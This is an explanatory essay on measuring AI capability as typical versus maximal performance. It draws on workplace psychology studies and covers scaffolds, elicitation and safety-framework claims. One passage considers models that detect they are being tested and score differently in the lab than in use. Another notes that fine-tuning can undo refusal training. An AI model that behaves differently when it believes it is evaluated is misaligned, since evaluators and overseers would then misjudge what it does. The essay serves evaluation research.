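# Typical and Maximal Performance as Measures of AI Capability

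## The distinction in psychology and the basic terms of AI testing

Typical performance is how well a person or machine usually does a task, and maximal performance is how well they could do it at best. Psychologists have distinguished between the two since the middle of the twentieth century, first in classifying tests and later in studying people at work, because someone who does a job well when asked may do it rather badly on an ordinary day.

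People who test artificial intelligence face a similar problem. A language model (a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text) might solve 40 of 100 programming problems when a tester just pastes them in, and 70 when the tester also lets it run its code and try again. Publications can report either number as the model's "capability". A company that wants to know how much good work its staff will get out of the model needs a number near 40. For an official worried about what a determined criminal could do with the model, the 70 is more useful, and so is knowing whether a more skilled tester could have reached 85.

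### Tests of ability and tests of habit

The American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided tests into two kinds, according to what the examiner wants to learn. A test of maximum performance shows how much or how well people can do at their best. Examples include intelligence tests and examinations in a particular skill or subject, and the examiner encourages candidates to earn the highest score they can. A test of typical performance shows, in Cronbach's words, "not what the person can do but what he does". The usual examples are questionnaires about personality and habits. Cronbach used courtesy to illustrate the distinction. Most applicants can be courteous during an interview, but the employer wants to know whether they will be courteous in daily work, when they are no longer on their best behavior.

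Later writers usually cite the 1960 edition of Cronbach's textbook for this division. The first edition, *Essentials of psychological testing*, appeared in 1949. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Klehe and Latham (2008) credit both editions but quote the 1960 wording.

Tests of maximal and typical performance can be distorted in different ways. Candidates cannot fake a high score on a vocabulary test, but they can deliberately score low, so an examiner measuring maximal performance has to get them to try. On a questionnaire about punctuality, a candidate who is always late can choose the flattering answers, so an examiner measuring typical performance would ideally have candidates forget they are being tested.

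### From tests to jobs

Cronbach was classifying tests, which employers use to predict how someone will perform. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) applied the distinction to job performance itself. In their account, maximum performance occurs when a worker knows that someone is evaluating the work, accepts an explicit or implied instruction to do their best, and works for a short enough time to stay focused. Typical performance occurs when the worker is not particularly aware of being evaluated, has had no such instruction, and works long enough for an observer to take an average.

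DuBois, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1993) gave the explanation for these three conditions that most later researchers adopted. They started from the common view that performance depends on ability and motivation, and they borrowed an analysis of motivation into three choices: whether to put effort into a task, how much effort to put in, and how long to keep it up. Each condition removes one of these choices. A cashier can hardly avoid working while her supervisor watches. Once she has accepted the instruction to do her best, she has settled how hard to work. If the task lasts only a few minutes, she needs little persistence. With motivation high for everyone, the remaining differences between people should come mainly from ability. In ordinary work all three choices are open, so the differences should reflect both ability and motivation.

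DuBois and colleagues also offered a less artificial definition of maximum performance, as how a worker performs when the job itself is most demanding. Xu (2010), in *Predicting Top Performance*, a thesis on sushi chefs that reviews this literature, gives the example of Canadian accountants between February and April, when tax returns are due. An accounting firm may care more about those weeks than about the rest of the year, while an insurance firm may have no such season and care mostly about average performance.

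The field began with a study of supermarket cashiers by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli. They studied two samples, of 635 and 735 people, from 12 supermarket chains; one sample consisted of new hires and the other of established staff. They measured maximum performance with a job sample test, in which cashiers processed items under test conditions, and typical performance over four weeks of daily work. They scored speed and accuracy in both settings and examined how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

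Test performance agreed poorly with daily work. Xu reports correlations between test and daily work of .14 and .32 for speed in the two samples, and .11 and .17 for accuracy. For scores that tend to rise together, a correlation runs from 0, where one score doesn't help predict the other, to 1, where it determines the other exactly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people on one measure that goes along with their differences on the other. The test therefore accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in daily speed in one sample and 10 percent in the other, and for 3 percent or less of the differences in accuracy. The measures were highly reliable, so random error cannot explain correlations this low.

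Some of the gap between cashiers' typical and maximal performance may still come from how the two were compared, because a special test session differs from a month at the till in more than how hard the cashier tries. Sackett later wrote that a fair comparison needs two reliable measures of the same kind, taken at the same level of detail and the same point in time. Klehe and Latham report that he judged studies in real workplaces to generally fall short of this, and laboratory studies to be too brief to capture performance over the long run.

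Even so, the finding mattered for hiring. Applicants taking a selection test know they are being judged, and they have every reason to do their best for the hour or two it lasts. The test can measure their maximum performance accurately, but employers want to know how the people they hire will perform over months. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, suggest that this mismatch may partly explain why psychologists have found it so hard to build selection procedures that account for more than 25 percent of the differences in job performance.

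### An experiment on effort

The explanation depends on people becoming more motivated when someone watches them, and for nearly twenty years researchers largely assumed this without testing it. In 2007, Klehe and Anderson tested it in *Working Hard and Working Smart* with 138 student volunteers. Participants spent 90 minutes looking up computer hardware prices on the websites of two competing retailers and typing them into a list. The experimenters chose this task because it was easy to learn but tedious. They blocked the quick-search function, so participants had to click through the catalogues and distinguish products whose names differed by a single letter. Eight volunteers quit and gave up their reward, saying the work was too boring or too strenuous.

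Participants spent most of the time alone at a computer with games and an open internet connection. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter returned, watched for five minutes, and left again. These five minutes were the maximum condition. If anyone asked, the experimenter said only that they were checking how things were going. Software recorded every action throughout, so Klehe and Anderson could measure effort directly, by time on the task and clicks. They judged skill separately, by how efficiently people organized their searches and by a short knowledge test.

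| | Alone, before the visit | Watched for five minutes | Alone, after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.54 | 10.63 | 7.87 |
| Correct prices entered per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of performance with knowledge | .33 | .50 | .25 |
| Correlation of performance with efficient searching | .45 | .60 | .40 |
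| Correlation of performance with time on task | .59 | .41 | .55 |
| Correlation of performance with clicks per minute | .41 | .21 | .44 |

Output during the visit was about a third higher than before it and a quarter higher than after. Effort declined over each period when participants worked alone but held steady while they were observed. The correlations also changed as the theory predicted. With the experimenter in the room, knowledge and good search habits became stronger predictors of performance, and effort became a weaker one. Confidence in one's own computer skills and enjoyment of the task, which are both related to motivation, also predicted performance less well.

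Even in the watched minutes, output was not a pure measure of ability, because time on task still predicted it alongside searching skill and knowledge. Klehe and Latham, who had MBA students rate one another's teamwork, found a clearer separation. Ability alone predicted maximum performance, while ability and motivation together predicted typical performance. The evidence from the cashiers is weaker than some summaries suggest. Xu writes that DuBois and colleagues found ability significantly correlated with maximum performance but not with typical performance. Klehe and Anderson describe the same study as showing that general mental ability predicted maximum speed slightly better. Both descriptions can be true, since one correlation can be statistically significant and another not even when they are nearly the same size, but the milder description is safer to rely on.

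Oddly, people searched a little less efficiently under observation than they did after the experimenter had left. Klehe and Anderson attributed this to distraction or anxiety about being evaluated. Xu reports that in another laboratory experiment, by Klehe, Anderson and Hoefnagels (2007), participants with little confidence in their own ability did worse in the maximum condition than in the typical one. So a procedure designed to draw out someone's best performance can make their performance worse. The term "maximum" describes what the experimenter was trying to elicit, and the resulting score may not be the highest that person could have reached.

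### Two ends of a continuum

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli did not claim that typical and maximum performance are sharply separate. Conditions can differ by degree in how closely people are supervised, how strongly they are told to do their best, and how long the period lasts. Klehe and Anderson treated five minutes as the maximum condition. Klehe and Latham used five days, accepting a weaker contrast in return for more observations. In such cases, a researcher can claim only that one condition was nearer the maximum end than another.

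Although typical and maximum performance lie on a continuum, it is a mistake to treat the best day in a long record of someone's ordinary work as their maximum. Klehe and Latham list this mistake among the shortcomings of earlier research. In a 2007 retrospective on the distinction, Sackett objected that a maximum has to be something the person can produce on demand. If a basketball player who sinks seven free throws out of ten when concentrating sinks ten in a row one day, the streak is luck and the player's maximum is still about seven.

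Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled the available studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of .42 between the two kinds of performance. This is well above the figures for the cashiers but still modest, as it means that one kind of performance accounts for about 18 percent of the variance in the other. If both kinds of score follow the usual bell curve, the best guess for someone whose maximum performance beats that of 84 percent of colleagues is that they beat about 66 percent in everyday work, with a wide margin of error. Between two employees picked at random, the one with the better maximum performance would also be better day to day in roughly 64 cases out of 100, compared with 50 by chance.

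A correlation of this sort measures how consistently people rank on the two scores, not how far apart the scores are. If every cashier worked exactly 30 percent faster during a test, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but test speed would overstate everyone's daily speed by 30 percent. The averages can also nearly coincide while the rankings differ greatly. Predicting typical from maximum performance therefore requires knowing both how well the rankings agree and how far apart the levels are, and the correlation of .42 measures only the agreement in rankings.

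The pooled figure also averages over varied results. Beus and Whitman found that the relationship changed with the complexity of the task, the type of performance measure and the setting of the study. They confirmed that ability is more closely tied to maximum than to typical performance. The features of timing they examined made no meaningful difference, which does not quite fit a theory that includes brevity among its three conditions. For estimating typical performance in a particular job, .42 is a poor substitute for direct measurement.

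### The basic terms of AI testing

The checkout study shows how a familiar phrase can cover two quantities. "How fast is this cashier?" could be answered from the test or from the month of records, and the two answers barely agreed. In metrology, a *measurand* is the quantity a tester means to determine, described closely enough that two people would measure the same thing. For example, "the length of the steel rod" is too loose for precise work because steel expands as it warms, so an engineer will ask for the rod's length at 20 degrees Celsius. "The model's programming ability" is also too loose. The share of 200 listed faults that the model repairs at the first attempt, under stated conditions, comes much closer to a measurand.

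When testing an AI model, the tester controls most of those conditions. The model's *configuration* is everything besides the task that affects the score. A few parts of it come up constantly, and a simple example can illustrate them. A program that sells train tickets charges children the adult fare, and a tester wants to see whether a model can fix it.

The *prompt* is the text the tester gives the model to work from. Here it might be the faulty code and the sentence "Children are paying the adult fare; please fix this." A different tester might add a page on how the railway sets its fares, and the score may well differ even though the task is the same.

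A *scaffold* is the program around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it act in steps. Given only a prompt, the model has to write its repair without testing it. A scaffold could let it open the program's files, buy a test ticket for a ten-year-old, see that the price is still wrong and try again.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The tester might collect a few thousand old faults from ticketing programs, each with a human programmer's repair, and train the model on them before giving it the children's fares. Unlike prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the tester needs deeper access.

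Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of text about the size of a short word. A *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before the tester stops it. Suppose the budget is 50,000 tokens and the ticketing program is long. A model that spends 49,000 tokens reading the program to find the faulty line, then runs out halfway through the repair, gets the same zero as a model that could not find the line. If the budget were doubled, their scores might differ.

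Finally, *elicitation* means changing a model's configuration to bring out the level of ability that the tester wants to measure. Suppose the model finds the faulty line and explains the fix in a clear paragraph, but the scoring program accepts only code and marks the answer wrong. The tester reads the transcript, adds "reply with the corrected code" to the prompt, and runs the test again, and the new answer passes. The added instruction gave the model no new information about train fares. In that respect the tester did what Klehe and Anderson's experimenter did by walking into the room, though the model's improvement is only loosely comparable to a person trying harder.

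## The two quantities defined for an AI system

A test score depends on both the model and its configuration. The notation s(M, c) means the expected score of model M in configuration c on a fixed set of tasks. If M solves an average of 62 out of every 100 tasks with a particular prompt, scaffold and token budget, then s(M, c) = 62, where c is that combination of settings. The definition uses the expected score because most models generate text partly at random, so the score varies between runs, and one lucky run of 67 doesn't make s(M, c) equal to 67.

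Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use almost the same notation, B(M, H), where H is the harness, another word for the scaffold. They object that leaderboards report the number as if it depended on M alone. In one of their examples, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the software repair problems in SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold that testers use for every model, and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers.

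With this notation, three quantities are easy to tell apart.

The *default score* is s(M, c₀), where c₀ is the one configuration the tester chose, usually a plain prompt, standard settings and a single attempt.

*Typical performance* is the mean of s over a stated distribution of use. If some population does a share p₁ of its work with the model in configuration c₁, a share p₂ in c₂ and so on, then

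T(M) = p₁ · s(M, c₁) + p₂ · s(M, c₂) + …

*Maximal performance* is the highest s over all the configurations that someone could build within a stated budget B of skill, access and compute:

X(M, B) = max s(M, c), over every c within B.

Typical performance (T) can be measured only after specifying a population, and maximal performance (X) only after specifying a budget. The same model will have a different T at a software firm than at a secondary school. Increasing the budget can never lower X, because every configuration available under the smaller budget is still available.

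An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so T is at most X if the budget covers every configuration the population uses. If the budget leaves some out, T can exceed X. For example, if evaluators have two days and a scaffold they built themselves, while customers use a product that a hundred engineers have spent a year improving, the customers' typical performance may well be higher than the evaluators' "maximum".

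The default score is neither T nor X, because testers choose c₀ for other reasons. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, runs every model in one common scaffold with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. It avoids commercial products because their tools and retry rules differ and change between releases, which would make the scores impossible to reproduce later. Those are sensible reasons when comparing models on equal terms, but customers do their daily work in the products, and a scaffold not tailored to any model is unlikely to be the best one for every model.

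A default score can err in either direction as an estimate of typical performance. For programmers who work in Claude Code on problems like those in SWE-bench Pro, 45.9 percent is nearly ten points too low. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, found errors both ways when they varied nothing but the wording. They gave seven small open models eight language tasks, and compared the score on the benchmark's original wording with the average over many natural rewordings of the same questions. In 38 of the 56 combinations the original wording gave a systematically different result, and in the worst cases the difference reached 15 points. It followed no pattern across models. On a rhyming task, the original wording understated one model from the Llama family and overstated one each from the Qwen and Gemma families. A tester therefore can't repair default scores by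 adding or subtracting a standard correction. (The rewordings did not come from real users, so their average is only a rough stand-in for typical performance.)

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A population uses two models, A and B, in the same four configurations and in the same proportions.

| Configuration | Share of use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
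| Plain chat | 50% | 40 | 52 |
| Chat with high reasoning effort | 30% | 55 | 54 |
| Chat with a tool for running code | 15% | 62 | 56 |
| Full scaffold with a carefully written prompt | 5% | 78 | 60 |
| **Typical performance** | | **49.7** | **53.6** |
| **Maximal performance** | | **78** | **60** |

Typical performance for A is 0.50 × 40 + 0.30 × 55 + 0.15 × 62 + 0.05 × 78 = 20 + 16.5 + 9.3 + 3.9 = 49.7. For B it is 26 + 16.2 + 8.4 + 3 = 53.6. If the budget covers only these four configurations, each maximum is the largest entry in its column.

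B scores 3.9 points higher than A in typical use, but A's best score is 18 points higher than B's. Good configuration raises A's score by 38 points and B's by only 8. Hardly anyone in this population configures A well, though, so the 78 it scores when well configured adds only 3.9 points to its average.

The default score depends on which row the tester picks. In plain chat, A scores 40 and B scores 52, both below typical performance, and B leads by 12. With high reasoning effort, A scores 55 and B scores 54, both above typical performance, and A leads by 1. A reader who sees only one of these pairs cannot tell whether its scores are above or below typical performance.

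Typical performance also depends on how people use the models. Suppose a training course moves a fifth of all use from plain chat to the full scaffold, so the shares become 30, 30, 15 and 25 percent. A's typical performance rises to 57.3 and B's to 55.2. A is now ahead, although neither model has changed.

Zhang and colleagues published a small set of real scores with the same pattern. They ran three models in three scaffolds, from minimal to elaborate, on 100 software repair tasks, twice each. GPT-5.4 scored 55.0, 58.5 and 63.5 percent, and GLM-5.1 scored 52.5, 56.5 and 65.5 percent. If each scaffold gets equal weight, GPT-5.4 has the higher average, 59.0 to 58.2, while GLM-5.1 has the higher maximum, 65.5 to 63.5. A rerun could easily erase either lead, because GPT-5.4's is only 5 solved attempts out of 600 and GLM-5.1's is only 4 out of 200. Equal weights also don't describe how any actual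 population uses the models.

### Is a fine-tuned model still the same model?

Suppose someone with access to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) fine-tunes both invented models on similar tasks. With the full scaffold, A's score rises from 78 to 86 and B's from 60 to 64. Does the score of 86 describe the original model A?

A configuration here includes any added training, so if the budget allows fine-tuning, A's maximal performance is 86. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, would describe the case differently. They identify a model with its architecture and weights, so fine-tuning produces a second model, and the 86 belongs to that model. They see no difference in kind between tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. They accept the 86 as indirect evidence about A if the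 tuning took very little compute compared with the original training, and they suggest that the amount of tuning needed might measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

Which description is better depends on what someone wants to know. An official deciding whether a company may publish A's weights should care about what other people can make from them, so 86 is the right number. A researcher who wants to know what A can already do needs to look more closely at the eight extra tasks in every hundred. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by how likely a model is to solve them within a compute budget, from those it practically never solves, through those it solves inconsistently, to those it solves reliably. If the untuned A solved those eight tasks on one attempt in twenty, fine-tuning mostly made an existing ability reliable, but if it failed thousands of times in a row,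 the training probably added something it lacked.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a related distinction between what a system has stored and the assistance it gets on a particular occasion. A worked example in the prompt is assistance that lasts only for that conversation, while fine-tuning changes what is stored in the weights. Either can make the score worthless, because almost any model would approach 100 if a tester pasted the answers into the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. A budget for maximal performance therefore has to forbid giving the model the answers, as well as limiting money and time.

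### Where the comparison with people fails

Psychologists keep tests of maximum performance short because people can concentrate fully only for so long. But *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, a guide to comparing people with machines, notes that researchers can put an algorithm through many repeated trials without worrying about fatigue. A short test can also keep a model well below its best. Millière and Rathkopf (2025), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe an experimental model that had to fill a blank in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks and jars. After a few rounds of internal computation it favored the wrong word, and after more rounds it favored the right one. Short tests are often a handicap for agents too, because an agent repairing a large program needs time to read files, run tests and recover from its mistakes.

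During a long run, the model's context may fill up with old error messages and become less relevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues call this context drift and attribute it to the scaffold, which controls what the context contains.

Effort also doesn't carry over neatly from people to models. A cashier decides how hard to work, but a model's user or tester sets its reasoning effort, tools and number of attempts, and the developer's training has already settled much of the rest, including which requests the model will refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers it toward the kind they prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task, and leaves its success rate when it does attempt one about the same. Such a trained disposition is the nearest thing a model has to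 motivation, but an experimenter can't change it simply by being present. A model's typical performance is also an average over the ways other people set it up, whereas a cashier's is an average over her own good and bad hours.

A scaffold may also do part of the model's job. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares scaffolds that leave different amounts of work to the model. Average scores are highest when the scaffold carries out every critical step and the model only fills in slots in a template, but the models then tie. Differences between models appear when the model has to do everything itself, although for the weakest ones the score no longer separates bad decisions from clerical failures. Klehe and Anderson's experimenter watched the volunteers but did not enter any prices for them, whereas a model's high maximal score may reflect work done by its scaffold.

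Finally, a model's performance may depend on whether it detects that it is being tested. Knowing that they are being evaluated is one of the conditions that define maximum performance for people, but nobody yet knows how much it matters for models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), lists test detection among the topics on which evidence about agents is still sparse. If a model does behave differently when its input looks like a test, its score in the laboratory won't match its score in the office, even when the prompt, tools and budget appear identical. Strictly, the signs of a test are then part of the configuration, but a tester may not know what they are or how to remove them. Detecting a test could raise or lower a model's score, just as some people did worse when watched.

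### Competence and performance

None of the definitions so far uses the word "capability". People disagree about what the word refers to, and this affects what they think a maximal score is evidence of.

Cognitive scientists would start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. Yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They expect things to fall, but their poor motor control hides it. Firestone wants researchers to make similar allowances for machines before they conclude from a failure that the machine lacks the ability.

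Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction so that it doesn't depend on human knowledge. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide competence in a language model.

One obstacle is an irrelevant demand in the task. Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by checking which one the model assigns a higher probability. The direct check often gives better results because it doesn't require the model to judge grammar. Another obstacle is too little computation, as with the glow sticks. The last is interference inside the model. Small networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2, can contain a correct general procedure while answers they memorized earlier still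 interfere with the output.

Maximal performance differs from competence because it is still performance, measured in the best configuration that the budget allows. If nothing within the budget removes an obstacle to showing the competence, the maximum will fall short of it. The maximum can also exceed the competence if the model has memorized the test or the scaffold has done the hard part of the task.

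The best objection to competence is that it can be used to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Language models did well on these, but their scores fell when other researchers shuffled the alphabet. The critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about whether counting is part of the ability or an obstacle to showing it, and the phrase "under ideal conditions" doesn't settle that.

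Millière and Rathkopf propose finding the cause of the failure and asking whether it lies in the parts of the system that produce its successes. This is a good criterion but hard to apply. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, such work requires access to a model's weights, which has mostly confined it to small models and narrow tasks. Firestone concedes that the theoretical status of the distinction is still under debate. Claims based on the distinction can still be tested to some extent, because removing an obstacle can confirm that an ability is missing. When researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language, so that his vocal tract no longer mattered, he still did not learn its grammar.

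*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) tries to measure competence in models that handle images as well as text. It compares how often a model succeeds at a step with no help, when the tester supplies the correct results of the earlier steps, and when the tester supplies wrong ones. Suppose a model must read two values off a chart and calculate the growth between them. If it succeeds 45 percent of the time alone and 90 percent of the time when given the right values, its failures come mainly from misreading the chart. The paper calls the success rate with correct earlier results "intrinsic capability", but that rate depends on which earlier steps the researcher listed, and it is still a score in one particular configuration.

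*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a stronger version of the competence view, in which a model can add if any circuit within it can add, whether or not that circuit is ever active. A model might then have an ability that no user could ever get out of it. Such an ability may interest someone studying how models work, but knowing about it is of little use to an employer or a regulator until someone finds a way to activate the circuit.

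### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin take their account of model capability from the philosophy of human abilities. On this account, roughly, a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition and the distinction between competence and performance.

They arrive at it by rejecting the simpler account that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds in at least one set of conditions. They think most people in the field hold this account without saying so. Maximal performance is in effect a numerical version of it, so their objection applies there too. Suppose a man called Kevin sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen every one of them before with its label. He succeeds reliably even though he can't detect forgeries. Similarly,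 if a tester instructs a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

Their full definition adds a requirement to the simpler account. There must be some conditions in which, across many test questions, the model's output is correct whenever the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task. "Trying" means only that this is the best explanation, and they don't claim that a model has a will. Their practical test for trying is that the output should change if, and only if, the tester changes something that matters to the task. If the tester replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while the model with the instruction will still answer 57. If the tester replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", a model that is adding will give the same answer as before.

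The evaluator then tries several configurations, discards the outputs that fail the test, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest in any configuration. Suppose a model declines 60 of 100 tasks, attempts 40 and gets 36 right. Its score s(M, c) is 36, but it succeeds on 90 percent of the tasks it attempts. Those 40 may have been the easy ones, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution about models that try only a narrow range of questions. To compare two models, they recommend testing each in the conditions that suit it best. For A and B, this means comparing 78 with 60, once the evaluator has checked that the outputs were real attempts.

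Harding and Sharadin themselves raise the most damaging objection to their account. A developer might train a model so thoroughly that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever anyone types. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. The same problem arises in philosophy with people who could do something if they tried but are unable to try. Harding and Sharadin mention a repair, which requires that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, and they suggest measuring availability by how probable the action is. But this would make ability depend on propensity, and keeping the two separate was a large part of the account's appeal.

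An evaluator can describe this case in terms of maximal performance without settling what an ability is. If the budget covers only prompts and scaffolds, the model's maximum for hate speech is zero. If it includes fine-tuning, the maximum may be high, because Harding and Sharadin note that even fine-tuning with no hostile purpose can easily undo this kind of training. The evaluator can report both maximums, each with its budget.

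### Capability as an inference from a theory

Jo and Wilson think that a benchmark score means nothing definite until the evaluator says what capability is and how it shows up in answers. Their starting point is classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, so that repeated testing closes in on the truth. They argue that this fails for language models, because the wording of a question pushes the result in a consistent direction and repetition doesn't remove the push. They add a term for it:

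observed score = true score + effect of the wording + random error

They then assume that the effect of the wording averages zero over all the natural ways of asking the question, so a model's true score is its mean score over those wordings. This true score resembles typical performance, with natural wordings in place of a population's configurations.

Jo and Wilson also prove that an ordinary benchmark cannot recover a model's true score. A model that scores 70 might have a true score of 70, with wording that neither helps nor hurts, or a true score of 60, with wording that adds 10 points. If the benchmark's author wrote every question in a similar style, the data would be the same in both cases, and adding more questions in that style wouldn't distinguish them. They propose rewording each question in many ways and averaging over the versions.

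Jo and Wilson's own proof supports using the average only if the rewordings resemble a fair sample of natural ones, and they concede that the full range of natural wordings is unknowable in practice. If another language model writes all the rewordings in a style of its own, the unknown 10 points may come back. A more general worry is that the theory fixes part of the answer in advance. Someone who defined the true score as the score under the best wording could fit the same answers and report a higher capability, and no one could tell from the test data which was right. Jo and Wilson could fairly reply that every evaluator makes such a choice, and that they at least state theirs.

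### The score and nothing more

The most cautious position ties claims about capability to the conditions of the test. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol and makes no assumptions about its internal mechanisms. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, holds that a score can be interpreted only together with the configuration that produced it. On the strictest reading, s(M, c) describes M only in c and supports no conclusion about M under other conditions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) goes slightly further and defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions.

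The attraction of the strict view is that nobody who holds it will claim too much. But nearly everyone who reads a score wants to know about a configuration that the tester did not try, and such predictions can succeed. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, collected published results on coding tasks and gave each model, each scaffold and each task a single number. In their formula, the chance of success depends on

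ability of the model + ability of the scaffold − difficulty of the task

They then used the formula to predict results for held-out pairings, in which the model and the scaffold had each appeared in the fitting data but never together. Its predictions were significantly better than a baseline that gave every pairing the task's average success rate. The formula should not have had this advantage if a score were informative only about its own configuration.

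Their success is limited because the formula adds the two abilities, which implies that a model that is better in one scaffold must be better in all of them. Models A and B, whose ranking reverses between plain chat and the full scaffold, could not exist if the formula were exactly true. Zhang and colleagues believe that the rankings of real models do reverse. They count six reversals out of nine possible in their grid, although three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is a single attempt in 200.

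*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) has better evidence. It measures how closely different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks, with higher values for closer agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.58. A ranking from one scaffold therefore predicts the ranking from another fairly well on CORE-Bench Hard, but may hardly predict it on OnlineMind2Web. To compare the models themselves on OnlineMind2Web, a tester has to run them in several scaffolds.

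## Deciding which quantity a claim needs

Suppose a tester reports that a model broke into 12 of 40 practice computer networks. One official concludes that the model can break into networks. Another notices that the 28 failures were on the better defended networks, and concludes that the model cannot break into those. The manager of a security firm concludes that her staff will find more flaws if they use the model. If the 12 break-ins were genuine, the first conclusion is correct, but the other two need measurements that the tester didn't make.

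The three conclusions differ in which configurations they cover. "Can" means that at least one configuration works. "Cannot" covers every configuration that some group of people could reach, and a forecast about the firm's staff covers the configurations they will use. A claim that a model will not fail requires knowing its worst results as well as its average.

| Claim | What it needs | Safety example | Product example |
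|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Maximal performance within the adversary's budget | The model cannot give a novice the help needed to make a known biological weapon | No customer can get the bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance |
| The model can do it | One sound success | The model can find and exploit an unknown security flaw | The agent can convert an old payroll program into a modern language |
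| Users will get it | Typical performance for those users | Hospital technicians who use the model will fix security flaws sooner | Support staff will answer more requests a day |
| It will not fail | Typical performance and the worst cases | The monitor will not miss an attempt to steal data | The invoicing agent will not pay a bill twice |

"Cannot" is the hardest of these to support, because a single working configuration refutes it. The budget B in X(M, B) has to match the skill, access and compute of the strongest adversary that the claim covers. For the bank, this may be a customer who spends an afternoon trying, while the claim about weapons has to cover people who will keep trying for months. Repeated failure in a single configuration is weak evidence. If a model fails 300 times out of 300, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its success rate in that configuration is below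 about 1 percent. But an attacker with a 1 percent chance per attempt is almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts, and the 300 failures are little evidence of how the model would perform with a better scaffold.

To show that a model can do something, one success is enough if the model did not already have the answer, nobody did the hard part for it, and luck is an unlikely explanation. Luck could easily explain a correct answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, but it hardly ever explains a working payroll program. A claim that goes beyond "can" may need more evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that its model Astra, given the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A single break-in would not have established this, because the claim covers many systems.

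Buyers often hear "can" as "usually does". A vendor who shows one converted payroll program hasn't shown how well the system would convert the next customer's, and that customer needs a measure of typical performance. Even a good average may not be enough. An invoicing agent that handles 99.9 percent of bills correctly makes ten mistakes a day at a firm with 10,000 bills a day, and the firm will want to know whether those mistakes are a few cents each or include a duplicate payment of a million dollars.

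### What current rules ask for

AI companies have published policies, often called safety frameworks, that say when a model needs extra protection before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that until then the company had relied on its models being too limited to cause severe harm in the areas it tracked, even without safeguards. That is a "cannot" claim, and the framework asks for matching evidence from tests, which should approximate everything the adversary in question could extract from the model. Testers therefore use the highest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and they may fine-tune the model if the company plans to publish its weights.

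OpenAI then describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". Both are right. Luck aside, the best observed score cannot exceed the maximum, so a high score can show that a model is dangerous, but a low score alone cannot show that it is safe. Anyone who wants to release a model because it "cannot" do something needs a further argument or a margin for error.

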